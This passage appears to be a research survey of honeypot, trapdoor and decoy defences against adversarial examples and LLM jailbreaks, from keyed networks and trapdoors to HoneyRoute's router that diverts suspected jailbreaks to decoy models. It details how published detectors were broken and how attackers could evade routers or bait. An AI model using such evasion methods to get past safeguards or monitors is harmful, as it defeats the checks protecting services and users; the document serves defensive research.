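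*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) proposes building a secret key into each copy of a network. Part of the key is a set of random numbers that rescale the network's internal channels, which encourages the copies to learn different weights. The other part is a polynomial with a threshold. Training penalises any internal activation for which the polynomial exceeds the threshold, and once the network is in use, such an activation raises an alarm.

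Two of the keys were 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 and 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3. For activations of zero or more, the first allows values up to about 0.28 and the second up to about 10.9. An attack that keeps activations within one copy's range may push them outside another's.

Shumailov and colleagues tuned the detectors to flag fewer than 1% of ordinary images and tested attacks between two differently keyed copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The second copy flagged 95.5% of the examples from one strong attack that made large changes, but only 0.3% of those from a 50-step PGD attack that made smaller changes. The PGD attack also cut the second copy's accuracy from 93.6% to 60.9%, so about a third of its examples got past both parts of the defence.

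The keys also have to be well separated. A third key, 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6, allows activations up to about 0.22. Attacks made on a small digit classifier with this key worked almost equally well on the copy limited to 0.28, but attacks made on that copy did not transfer as well to the classifier with the third key. The need for separation reduces the number of useful keys, and very narrow ranges make a network hard to train. Shumailov and colleagues suggested a separate key for each bank and several dozen for the mass market, rather than one for every camera.

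Unexpectedly, adversarial examples carried traces of the copy used to make them. A company could use these traces to find out which customer's device an attacker had studied. A simple classifier was used to attribute examples to one of four keys. For attacks made with the fast gradient sign method, it was right about 90% of the time when it named either of the two more distinctive keys. With several attack methods mixed together, it attributed only 40% of the examples correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

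Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, trained the models in a set to resist one another's attacks directly. Each model learns the ordinary task, and for every pair the training adds the penalty

max(0, Lᵢ(x + ε ∇ₓLⱼ) − Lᵢ(x))

where Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the losses of models i and j. The penalty is positive if a step along model j's gradient raises model i's loss. A second version imitates the fast gradient sign method, and another term pushes the models' gradients apart. The company then gives each customer one of these "adversarially disjoint" models at random.

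The transfer penalties reduced transfer more than training for different gradient directions did. When Abdelnabi and Fritz trained three models only to have different gradient directions, the models' accuracy on one another's adversarial examples was 21%. Accuracy was 85.9% with the transfer penalties alone and 96.2% with both. This agrees with the proofs in *TRS* that perpendicular gradients alone don't prevent transfer. Luring has no transfer penalty, which may be one reason it did less well on CIFAR-10.

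Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.031, the disjoint models kept 95.8% accuracy in a set of three and 89.9% in a set of eight, compared with 59.0% for a set of adversarially trained models. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 93%, almost the same as for a single undefended model. The figures under attack can be higher than this, so they evidently leave out images that the models already got wrong.

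### Attackers who collect several copies

An attacker may buy more than one device or steal more than one model. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested this with a set of four models. Attacks made on three of them at once reduced the accuracy of all three to zero but left the fourth at 96.9%. The extra surrogates didn't help as they usually do, because the training had separated each model from all the others. An attacker who held all four could fool them all.

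This separation covers only the models trained together. Abdelnabi and Fritz assume that the attacker doesn't have the training data, and their loss has no term that separates these models from a public model or from a surrogate that the attacker trains. The defender also has to decide in advance how many models to make. With more than five, the researchers couldn't train on every pair at once and had to sample three models at each step.

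Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, looked for a method that can keep adding models. In their scenario, a company replaces its model each time one leaks, and the attacker keeps all the old versions. To make a new version, the company does the following:

1. Choose a point in the original network's feature space that lies away from the real classes.
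2. Alter computer-generated images until their features match that point.
3. Add these images to the training data, labelled as the class that the company wants to protect, and train a new model from scratch.
4. Make 50 candidates in this way. Each time a replacement is needed, choose the one that best resists attacks made with all the leaked versions.

The extra images shift the decision boundary differently for each version. On CIFAR-10, the versions averaged 91.4% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 92.1% for the original model. Targeted attacks made on one version succeeded against another only 19% of the time on average. But attacks made with all seven earlier versions succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time. A filter designed to detect attacks made on leaked versions reduced this to 22.5%.

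A defender who measured only pairs of versions would have badly underestimated the danger. The comparison with the disjoint models is inexact because the two studies used different attacks. But a model added to the sequence later can't change the versions already released, whereas Abdelnabi and Fritz adjusted all their models together. Joint training is also slow. Training eight models with the *TRS* method took more than 100 minutes for one pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 35 seconds for one of Ding and colleagues' versions.

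A similar problem appears when buyers cooperate. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposed selling each buyer a different copy of a model. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, tested attacks by buyers who pool their copies, each containing a different "attractor", a planted pattern meant to draw attacks towards itself. With attractors of fixed strength, the attack success rate rose in proportion to the number of copies pooled, and the attacks depended more on the original model that all the copies shared. Adjusting the attractors' strength held the success rate at around 15%, even with many copies.

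More recent evidence suggests that defences built on the same principle can share weaknesses even if their details are secret. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. Attacks prepared against one purifier succeeded against others 80.4% of the time on average, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255, so switching between purifiers at random would give little protection. All the systems used the same classifier behind the purifier, which made the attacks easier than they would be against an unknown system.

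The study did not cover luring, disjoint models or keyed networks, and purifiers are designed to make a model robust, not different. But the study gives defenders a reason to test whether two networks trained with the same luring recipe also share weaknesses. If they do, an attacker could learn a good deal about one network by training their own copy.

### Training the real model against public ones

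Sitawarin and colleagues started from the models that attackers can already download. Their defence, PubDef, leaves those models as they are and trains the real model to resist attacks prepared on them:

1. Sort public models by how their developers trained them: in the ordinary way, to resist blur and noise, or to resist adversarial examples under one of two measures of perturbation size.
2. Choose one model from each group.
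3. Run PGD on these models to produce altered versions of the training images.
4. Train the real model on ordinary images and, at each step, on altered images from one randomly chosen source.

In ordinary adversarial training, the defender has to attack the model again at every step because its weaknesses keep changing. PubDef's attacks come from fixed models, so the defender can prepare them all in advance. The researchers estimate that this roughly halves the computation needed for a 50-epoch training run.

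They tested the result with 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models, for a total of 264 attacks, and reported the accuracy under the most damaging one.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, under attack | ImageNet, ordinary images | ImageNet, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
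| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

*Results from Sitawarin and colleagues, whose text also gives the last ImageNet figure as 62.3%.*

Training covered only four of the 264 attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Accuracy under the attacks used in training was 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 70.6% on ImageNet, so resistance carried over well to unfamiliar models and methods, especially on CIFAR-10. Attacks prepared on four public models at once were no more effective than the best attack prepared on a single model, though the researchers tried only a simple way of combining the models.

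One of their experiments is also relevant to deploying models at random. They trained four models, each to resist attacks from a different public model, and worked out the best random strategy for choosing among them. Against an attacker who also chose well, the expected accuracy was 73.0%. A single model trained on all four kinds of attack kept at least 90.4% accuracy against each. The four models were not adversarially disjoint, so the result doesn't rule out random deployment, but it shows that training one model on several kinds of attack can work better than choosing among specialised models at random.

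PubDef has the same weaknesses as other defences against transfer attacks. An attacker who has the model's parameters can reduce its accuracy to zero. A query-based attack with 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%. Adding random noise to each input raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could get past the defence by training a private surrogate, perhaps using the real model's answers as labels.

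A defender could combine this method with a decoy by also training the real model to resist attacks generated on the decoy. The decoy could then be an ordinary, accurate classifier and would not need a loss that distorts its scores. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try this, but their results against attacks from unfamiliar models suggest that it could stop many attacks generated using only the decoy.

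## Trapdoors trained into the model itself

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, trained trapdoors into the real model, whereas luring puts a decoy in front of it. Trapdoors are deliberate weaknesses designed to be easier to find than the model's natural ones.

### Planting a trapdoor

The method comes from backdoor attacks, in which a saboteur slips altered examples into a model's training data so that a secret pattern later produces an answer of the saboteur's choice. Here the defender plants the pattern. To guard one label, t, against attackers who want the model to give that answer, the defender does the following:

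1. Choose a faint pattern, Δ. Shan and colleagues used a small square of random noise, 6 pixels by 6, blended into a corner of the image at a strength of 10%. A pixel with brightness 100 under a pattern value of 255 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 255 = 115.5.
2. Add the pattern to some of the training images from other classes and label them t.
3. Train the model on the ordinary and altered images together.
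4. Run many images containing the pattern through the trained model and average their activations just before the final output step. This average is the trapdoor's signature, S.
5. For each new input x′, compute the cosine similarity between its activations, g(x′), and the signature. Flag the input if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The third step minimises a loss with two terms:

L(x, y) + λ · L(x + Δ, t)

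The first term rewards the correct answer, y, on an ordinary image, and the second rewards the answer t whenever the pattern is present. The weight λ balances the two. For a false positive rate of 5%, the defender sets the similarity threshold so that only 5% of harmless images exceed it.

To guard every label, the defender plants one trapdoor for each and adds up the trapdoor terms in the training loss. Shan and colleagues made each trapdoor pattern from five small squares scattered across the image. The detector compares an input only with the signature for the label the model assigned to it. Training took at most 50% more passes through the data than usual, even for a face recogniser with 1,283 labels.

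A gradient-based attacker who wants the model to output t searches for nearby images with a low loss for t. Training has created a region of such images near almost every image, so the attack should end up there. In most of the tests, PGD could change a pixel by only 8 steps out of 255, which is often too little to copy the noise square. But the detector checks only activations, and smaller changes can produce similar ones.

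Shan and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the model's parameters but neither the training data nor the detector. If the detector leaks, the defender can train new trapdoors.

### What the theorem covers

The defence comes with a proof about trapdoors that work with error μ. This means that adding Δ to any input that the model would otherwise classify differently produces the answer t with a probability of at least 1 − μ. Let A(x) be the attacker's altered version of x. Theorem 1 concerns attacks that satisfy

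cos(g(A(x)), g(x + Δ)) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1

According to the theorem, if the attacked image and the image with the trapdoor produce nearly the same activations, the attack also produces the answer t with a probability of at least 1 − μ.

A second theorem allows for attackers whose images differ from those the defender used to plant the trapdoor. If no event's probability differs by more than ρ between the two collections, the guarantee weakens to 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, it is 92% when μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05. A defender therefore benefits from planting the trapdoor in a large and varied set of images.

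The result is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from g alone, so two inputs with nearly the same activations will usually get the same answer. The theorem shows that inputs resembling the trapdoor succeed, but detection depends on the converse, that successful inputs resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that attackers will always follow the trapdoors, and they rely on experiments instead.

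### Tests against standard attacks

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB) and faces from YouTube videos. Shan and colleagues ran six targeted attacks on each task. These were the fast gradient sign method, PGD, two methods that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and two that work even when a model's gradients are hidden or misleading. With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, whether or not the model had trapdoors.

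| Task | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Detection of the hardest attack to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| GTSRB | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0% |
| YouTube faces | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8% |

*Results with a trapdoor for every label and a false positive rate of 5%, from Shan and colleagues.*

The trapdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.04%. False alarms are a bigger drawback, because a service that rejected every flagged input would turn away one harmless image in 20. Lowering the false positive rate to 2% reduced detection to 88.3% in the worst case.

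The trapdoor detector also did better than three earlier detectors. On CIFAR-10 it caught 97% of attacks on average, while the others caught 93%, 90% and 78% at similar or higher false positive rates. The gap was widest when the attacker tried to make the model very confident in a wrong answer. One of the earlier detectors then caught fewer than 2% of attacks, while the trapdoor detector caught at least 97%. Shan and colleagues explain that an attack pushing harder towards the target label is less likely to stop at a minor weakness and more likely to reach the trapdoor.

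### Attacks prepared on other models

An attacker might try to avoid the trapdoors by building attacks on another model. Shan and colleagues first tried the surrogate attack of Papernot and colleagues on a traffic-sign model with a trapdoor for one label. The surrogate learned the trapdoor too, and the real model's detector caught more than 95% of the attacks built on the surrogate. The queries near the decision boundary that make a surrogate useful also carry information about the trapdoor.

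In the next test, the attacker knew everything about the trapdoor and trained it out of a copy of the model. The pattern then produced its label only about 2% of the time, down from 99%. The detector caught just 7.42% of attacks made on the cleaned traffic-sign model, but attacks made on cleaned models rarely worked on the real ones. Across three tasks and six attacks, between 0% and 6.7% transferred. In the final test, the attacker had the model from before the trapdoor was added, and no more than 3% of attacks made on it transferred to the trapdoored version.

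This last result is surprising, since models trained on the same data usually share many weaknesses. Shan and colleagues conclude that the trapdoor changes the model enough to stop attacks from transferring. However, all these attacks had to produce a specific wrong answer, and none used a method designed for transfer. Such attacks often fail to transfer between ordinary models too. The comparison did not include a pair of ordinary models, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the trapdoor.

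The original and trapdoored models have almost the same accuracy, but attacks on one seldom work on the other. If the effect is real, it also matters to designers of separate decoys, who want this combination. Shan and colleagues did not test untargeted attacks or transfer in the opposite direction.

An attacker could also use backdoor-detection tools to search the model for signs of tampering. These tools look for a few labels that behave differently from the rest. One of them, Neural Cleanse, stops working when more than 36% of the labels have a backdoor, and it found nothing in models with a trapdoor for every label.

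### Carlini's break

After a computer security conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, offered to test the defence, and its designers gave him their code. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports that he cut the detection rate to 0% at a false positive rate of 10%, while keeping the perturbation within the original limit of 8/255.

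The detector's AUROC fell to 0.02, far below the 0.5 that guessing would give, which means the adversarial examples nearly always looked less like the trapdoor than ordinary images did. The defender could flag images with unusually low similarity to the trapdoor, but the attacker could then aim for an ordinary level of similarity.

The break exposed a flaw in the basic idea, which is that a trapdoor adds an easy route to the wrong answer but leaves the model's natural weaknesses in place. A standard attack takes the easy route because its objective doesn't penalise detection. An attacker who also optimises to evade the detector can find another route by following the gradient of the detector's score, which changes smoothly with the image.

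Carlini's main improvement was to pursue one goal at a time. While the image fooled the classifier, the attack changed it only to evade the detector. If the classifier labelled the image correctly again, the attack returned to fooling the classifier, while avoiding changes that would make the image easier to detect. An attack that adds the two goals together can use too much of its small perturbation budget on one of them.

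*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows the whole session, which lasted about two and a half hours. The AUC fell to 0.40 after 72 minutes, 0.25 after 116 and 0.017 by the end. The defence's designers had already tried an attack that combined the two goals, without success, and Carlini could not explain why his version worked.

Hiding the signature did not help, because an attacker can estimate it by running a standard attack on many images and averaging the resulting activations. The average will be close to the signature because the defence is designed to make standard attacks produce activations that resemble it. A trapdoor that attracts attacks more reliably therefore also lets the attacker estimate the signature more accurately.

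Carlini adds a more general argument. Suppose an attacker can find two adversarial examples for the same image whose activations are perpendicular. No single signature can be close to both, since its cosine similarity with at least one of them is 0.71 or lower. If the detector's threshold is above 0.71, an attacker who picks one of the two at random will escape at least half the time. The defender would need a second signature to catch both, and the attacker could then look for a third kind of example.

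### Random neurons and a second break

Shan and colleagues responded in the final version of their paper by having the detector compare only a random sample of neurons and by allowing several trapdoors for each label. The defender can change the sample at any time.

An invented example shows how sampling neurons can help the detector. If the signature is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the attacker's activations are (1, 1, 1, −3), their cosine similarity is zero, so comparing all four neurons shows no match. Comparing only the first three shows a perfect match. To evade detection reliably, the attacker's activations have to differ from the signature on almost any sample the detector might draw.

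On MNIST, an attacker who knew the exact trapdoor still succeeded nearly 90% of the time when the detector used every neuron. When the detector used a random 5% of neurons, the success rate fell to 40%. Extra trapdoors made little difference to this attack. Against an attacker who had to estimate the signatures, sampling neurons and adding trapdoors together brought the success rate to just below 40%. Each figure is based on 50 attacks, ten on each of five models.

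Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary and accept that Carlini's attacks effectively break the basic version. The repaired detector still missed about two in five attacks on an easy dataset. Shan's team had little time to develop attacks aimed at the repair, and Carlini did not test it.

The next break came in 2021, when Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, turned Carlini's method into a general attack on detectors and used it on four published defences (*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*). They describe the trapdoor defence as including random sampling of neurons. On CIFAR-10, with the detector set to a false positive rate of 5%, all their targeted attacks succeeded, whereas Shan and colleagues had reported a 2% success rate for earlier attacks. When the detector was strict enough to flag half of all harmless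 images, 92% to 93% of the attacks still succeeded. The designers of the defence confirmed that the examples evaded their detector.

Bryniarski and colleagues don't specify how many neurons the detector sampled or whether each label had several trapdoors, so their result doesn't directly show what happens to the 40% figure. They also gave the attacker full access to the detector, which the original threat model rules out. But Carlini had already broken the basic version without the signature, and no strong result supports the repair against these attacks.

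Trapdoors still catch attackers who don't adapt to them. When Bryniarski and colleagues ran the plain fast gradient sign method, the detector's AUC was 0.994. A defender who expects mostly off-the-shelf attacks could use trapdoors as an alarm, but should not treat the lack of an alarm as evidence of safety. Readers may also not learn that the defence has been broken, since *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems (2025)* repeats the original detection claims without mentioning either break.

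### Watermarks and secret decoys

Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022), in *HoneyModels*, moved the detector from the model's activations to the image itself. The defender uses a secret key to choose a watermark, which is a set of pixels and a value for each. The defender adds it to part of the training data and gives those images wrong labels. The model learns to misclassify images that carry the watermark, so an attacker who follows its gradients should reproduce part of the watermark without noticing. A simple classifier then checks the selected pixels of every input.

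HoneyModels performed much worse than trapdoors. On MNIST, the classifier caught 54.0% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 14.1% of ordinary images. The abstract states that HoneyModels reveal 69.5% of adversaries, but the results give that figure as the classifier's overall accuracy. With equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary images, the two rates give an accuracy of about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the classifier caught 50.5% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 37.8% of ordinary images, which is hardly usable.

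Detection depended on how much of the image the attack changed. Because PGD changes pixels all over the image, the classifier caught every PGD example on MNIST, with 4.9% false positives. Attacks that search for the smallest sufficient change leave less of the watermark behind.

Abdou and colleagues also tested whether attackers could notice the trap in their own adversarial examples, a question Shan and colleagues had left open. They compared samples of 50 examples made on a HoneyModel with samples made on an ordinary model. In most cases, the statistical differences were no larger than those between samples from the same model. That helps the defender, who has the key needed to look for the watermark, while the attacker does not. But the researchers assumed that the attacker doesn't know whether the model is a HoneyModel, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who suspect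 one and try to avoid it.

IBM's *Detecting adversarial attacks through decoy training* (2022), US patent 11501156, describes a defence that uses a similar secret. The defender generates decoy data from ordinary data and trains an already trained network on it. The network overfits the decoys, so attacks that follow its gradients drift towards them. A further check on the network's output classifies each input as ordinary or a decoy.

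IBM argues that its method doesn't depend on hiding the design. Publishing a cryptographic algorithm doesn't reveal the keys, and likewise an attacker who knows everything about decoy training still doesn't know which decoys the defender chose. Carlini's break makes the comparison less reassuring, because attacks that converge on a decoy can show the attacker where it is, whereas encrypted messages are supposed to reveal nothing about the key. He did not test IBM's method, so it is uncertain how easily an attacker could recover its decoys.

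### Trapdoor words for text classifiers

Le, Park and Lee (2020) adapted trapdoors to text in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*. They used them to defend against universal triggers, which are short phrases that change a classifier's answer when an attacker adds them to almost any text. In one example, putting "zoning zoombie" in front of "this movie is awesome" made a classifier label the review negative. Two-word triggers cut a convolutional classifier's accuracy on film reviews to below 3%.

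To find a trigger, the attacker starts with an arbitrary phrase and repeatedly swaps in the words that most increase the chance of the chosen answer across a collection of texts. DARCY plants trapdoor words for this search to find. To guard the label "positive", the defender might add "queen gambit" to some negative reviews, relabel them positive and train the classifier on them as well. A second network learns to recognise the trapdoor words from the classifier's last layer. This works better than checking a text for the exact words, because the attacker may find close neighbours instead.

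Random trapdoor words sometimes damaged the classifier, so the method chooses them one at a time. It looks for words that move texts well away from the other classes, while keeping trapdoors for the same label close in meaning and those for different labels far apart. Choosing five trapdoors per label took 14 seconds on a film-review dataset.

Le and colleagues tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Against an attacker unaware of the trapdoors, DARCY's AUC was 99% in most cases, with under 1% false positives on average. A more careful attacker ignored the 20 best words at every step, in case they were bait. One trapdoor was then often too few:

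| Dataset | One trapdoor per label | Five trapdoors per label | Detector without trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 50.7% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| Subjectivity (SJ) | 41.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 1.6% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| News topics (AG) | 40.7% | 94.0% | 84.0% |

*Share of attacks detected when the attacker skips the best 20 words, for classifiers based on the language model BERT, from Le and colleagues.*

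For the last column, the defender attacked the classifier several times and trained a detector on the resulting triggers. With BERT, this simpler method did nearly as well as five trapdoors overall and better on one dataset, at similar false positive rates. The trapdoors helped more with recurrent networks, an older design. On the SST reviews, five trapdoors caught 89.4% of attacks on a recurrent network, compared with 35.9% for the simpler detector.

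An attacker who knew about the trapdoors could collect likely ones by running the attack ten times, train a copy of the detector, and choose triggers that the copy missed. This cut detection almost to zero when each label had one trapdoor, but detection stayed above 98% with ten or more. Extra trapdoors helped much more here than they had against Carlini's attacks on images. Le and colleagues suggest that the trigger search keeps returning to the same few phrases, even from random starting points, so repeated attacks reveal only some of the trapdoors. A search that explored more widely might find the rest.

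The defence was less effective against attackers with access to the real detector. Detection fell sharply with any number of trapdoors, though using five made the drop smaller for convolutional classifiers. The method also covers only universal triggers, which are phrases that work across many texts. Le and colleagues left attacks that rewrite each text separately to future work.

### Answers as bait

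*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applies the honeypot idea to language models without trying to detect attackers. The bait is an answer that looks like a successful jailbreak but has no practical use. In one example, a request for malware gets instructions that begin with tapping the Ctrl key three times. The judge models that score automated attacks may count such an answer as a success.

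The training still penalises useful and useless harmful answers alike, so that the model should refuse if it can. It adds a preference term that makes the useless answer more likely than the useful one if the refusal fails. With s(y) as the average log-probability per token that the model gives to answer y, the term is

−log sigmoid(β · (s(useless) − s(useful) − m))

The penalty falls as the model's preference for the useless answer grows. The margin m sets how large that preference should be, and β sets how sharply the penalty changes.

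Automated judges flagged 90.6% of the bait answers as harmful, compared with 93.3% of the genuinely harmful ones. People rated the bait at 1.50 out of 4 for usable detail and the genuine answers at 3.38. The bait was not always harmless, since a stronger judge told to look for useless answers still considered 36.1% of it usable.

Adding the bait to two existing defences lowered the average success rate of attacks in seven of eight tests, by about 12 percentage points overall. In the eighth, an adaptive attack on a Llama-3 model, the rate rose from 47.4% to 54.6%. The answers that attackers did obtain from a Qwen-3 model were less useful. Human ratings of them fell from 2.43 to 1.71 under one defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 under the other. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most about 1.5 points.

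An attacker can respond by using the stronger judge or reading the answers themselves. Simko and colleagues expect this to make large-scale misuse more expensive because the attacker must pay for a slower judge or human time.

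## Routing suspicious requests to a separate decoy model

A trapdoor is part of the model it protects, so an attacker who avoids it is still attacking the real model. A separate decoy keeps attackers away from the real model only if they attack the decoy instead. The defender can plant a lure that leads attackers to the decoy or divert suspicious requests to it.

### Luring attackers with planted tokens

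*Using honeypots in a decentralized framework to defend against adversarial machine-learning attacks* (Younis, 2018), a master's thesis from what is now Toronto Metropolitan University, proposes a defence for online machine-learning services. It assumes that attackers see only inputs and output labels, as in the surrogate attack of Papernot and colleagues. The defence is a decentralised network of high-interaction honeypots, which run real services. Honeytokens (planted items, such as false credentials, that only an intruder would use) draw the attacker towards a decoy model.

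The network is meant to stop attackers from learning the real model's labels and approximating its architecture, draw them to the decoy, and make the attack require an infeasible amount of computation. The last goal looks especially hard to meet, because the surrogate attack needed only a few thousand queries. The thesis's abstract doesn't report how many attackers followed the tokens or whether attacks prepared on the decoy failed on the real model.

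Few honest users should reach the decoy by accident, but the lure works only if attackers find a token and prefer it to the public interface, which they can already use.

### HoneyRoute's router and decoys

Jin (2026), in *HoneyRoute*, sorts the requests instead. The system sits in front of a language model and handles each request as follows:

1. An embedding model with 0.8 billion parameters turns the request into a list of 1,024 numbers. Its parameters never change.
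2. Seven small classifiers, one for each kind of attack, read those numbers and each produce a score between 0 and 1. The kinds include jailbreaks, malicious code and resource abuse.
3. The router divides each score by that classifier's own threshold and keeps the largest result, called the margin.
4. If the margin is at least 1, the request goes to a decoy. Otherwise it goes to the real model.

For example, a score of 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.9, and the request goes through. A score of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.6 gives a margin of 1.1, and the router diverts the request. Each classifier has only about 70,000 parameters, so the defender can add one for a new kind of attack within minutes.

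There are two decoys. The scripted decoy uses no model. It picks from a set of prepared replies, imitates the real service's error messages and rate limits, and plants bait such as a false credential. If someone later uses the credential, the defender can link them to the session. The other decoy, which Jin calls the trained replica, is a language model that uses the same chat format as the real one and records everything the attacker does. In the experiments, it was an existing public model from the same family as the real model, not one trained to copy the real model's answers. Jin suggests using the scripted decoy against floods of requests, and the replica against jailbreaks and model extraction.

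### Detection and false alarms

The main detection test used 103 requests, 61 malicious and 42 harmless. The router caught 91.8% of the malicious requests (its recall), and 90.3% of the requests it flagged were malicious (its precision). It added a median delay of 38 milliseconds.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoneyRoute's router | 91.8% | 90.3% | 38 milliseconds |
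| Llama Guard 4, a public safety classifier | 88.5% | 100% | 68 milliseconds |
| The real model, prompted to act as a classifier | 100% | 100% | 14.8 seconds |

*Results on the same 103 requests, from Jin.*

Jin also reports a false positive rate of zero at 95% recall, which doesn't fit these figures. At 91.8% recall, the router caught 56 of the 61 attacks. At 90.3% precision, it flagged 62 requests in all, so six of the 42 harmless requests (14.3%) were false alarms. Catching 95% of the attacks would require a lower threshold, which would still flag those six. The zero may come from measuring each kind of attack separately, since Jin also reports perfect separation within every kind.

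False alarms look more serious in a larger test with about 600 attacks and 500 harmless requests. The router's recall rose to 98.0%, but its precision fell to 82.0%, which implies about 129 false alarms, or a quarter of the harmless requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 92.2% of the attacks with about 19 false alarms. Harmless technical questions in Chinese accounted for 43 of the router's errors.

Rewording an attack rarely hid it from the router, which caught all 100 disguised variants in one test. In another test, the attacker could see the router's score, tried five paraphrases in each of four rounds and kept the lowest-scoring one each time. Only one of 40 attacks fell below the threshold. But 20 paraphrases per attack is a small search compared with the automated attacks that broke the trapdoor defence. Jin didn't test attackers who could use the router's gradients or who estimated its threshold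 through repeated queries.

### Honest users in the decoy

More than half the requests in these tests were malicious. Attacks are probably a much smaller share of traffic on a public service, so even with a modest false positive rate, most requests sent to the decoy would come from honest users.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are malicious. With 91.8% recall, the router sends about 92 of them to the decoy. In a separate stress test, it diverted seven of 100 harmless requests. At that rate, about 7,000 of the 99,900 harmless requests also go to the decoy, so only 1.3% of the decoy's traffic is malicious.

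| False positive rate | Malicious requests diverted | Harmless requests diverted | Malicious share of the decoy's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (stress test) | 92 | 7,000 | 1.3% |
| 14.3% (main detection test) | 92 | 14,300 | 0.6% |
| 25% (larger test) | 98 | 25,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% (hypothetical) | 92 | 100 | 48% |

*Expected results for 100,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, calculated from Jin's detection rates. The last row assumes a recall of 91.8%.*

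The 7% false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only 100 harmless requests, but even half that rate would send about 3,500 honest requests to the decoy. The rate would have to fall below 0.1% for attackers to make up half of the decoy's traffic.

This undermines Jin's statement that the system doesn't change what harmless clients see. Clients diverted by mistake get answers from another model without explanation, and those answers may contain a false credential. If nearly everyone sent to the decoy is honest, the decoy has to give useful answers, and the defender can't treat a recorded session as evidence of an attack.

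The real model could serve as a second, slower check, reviewing the diverted requests and sending the harmless ones back. It made no mistakes on the 103 requests when Jin used it as a classifier, but only 42 of those were harmless, which is too few to establish a false positive rate anywhere near 0.1%. In the example, the check would also delay about 7,000 harmless requests by nearly 15 seconds each.

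### How closely the decoys match the real model

Jin measured fidelity by sending 300 harmless requests to the decoys and using another language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the real model's. The replica's answers matched in 264 of the 284 pairs that the judge could assess, or about 93%.

Jin tested the scripted decoy using the replica's answers with bait added, not the library of prepared answers, so the experiment measured only how much the bait revealed. When every answer ended with a false credential, agreement fell to 7.6%. In a subtler version, the decoy added bait only when a request looked suspicious and worded it as a natural aside. Agreement rose to 88.9%, and 25 of 30 attack requests still received bait.

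The 7.6% figure depends heavily on the order in which Jin showed the judge the two answers. Reversing the order raised agreement to about 80%, apparently because the judge then treated the added credential as boilerplate. The figures for the replica and for selective bait were much more stable. Those two figures exclude pairs that the judge couldn't assess. Counting all of those pairs as mismatches would lower fidelity to 88% for the replica and about 75% for selective bait.

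Selective bait was not very selective either, since 38.7% of the harmless requests triggered it, as did 25.6% of those in a smaller sample from another day. Raising the score threshold for bait from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the share of harmless requests whose scores triggered it from 22.3% to 6.7%, but it also cut the share for attack requests from 88% to 65%.

The replica needs no bait because the defender can record the whole session without changing any answers. Jin presents this as a way to avoid the conflict between imitating the real model and tracing the attacker. However, the log records only what attackers do in that session, whereas a false credential can reveal them if they use it later and elsewhere.

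High agreement on harmless requests is also weak evidence that the decoy would fool an attacker. Someone developing a jailbreak wants to know whether the model refuses a particular harmful request, and the fidelity test included no harmful requests. An attacker with two accounts could also send a suspicious prompt from one and ordinary questions from the other, then compare the speed and style of the answers. Jin doesn't report how often two answers from the real model match, so it's unclear how conspicuous a 7% mismatch rate would be.

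### Following whole conversations

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns that each look innocent. HoneyRoute tracks the margin throughout the conversation to catch this. Jin tested the tracker on 44 conversations written by a language model, 14 of them attacks.

In the attacks, the average margin rose from 0.94 on the first turn to 1.51 on the fifth. In harmless conversations it stayed between 0.92 and 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. Diverting a conversation as soon as any turn reached that threshold caught every attack but also diverted 73% of the harmless conversations. Adding up suspicion across turns was worse, flagging 97% of harmless conversations. The best rule used the trend, flagging a conversation only if its margin both rose and ended high. It caught all 14 attacks and flagged only 6.7% of the harmless conversations.

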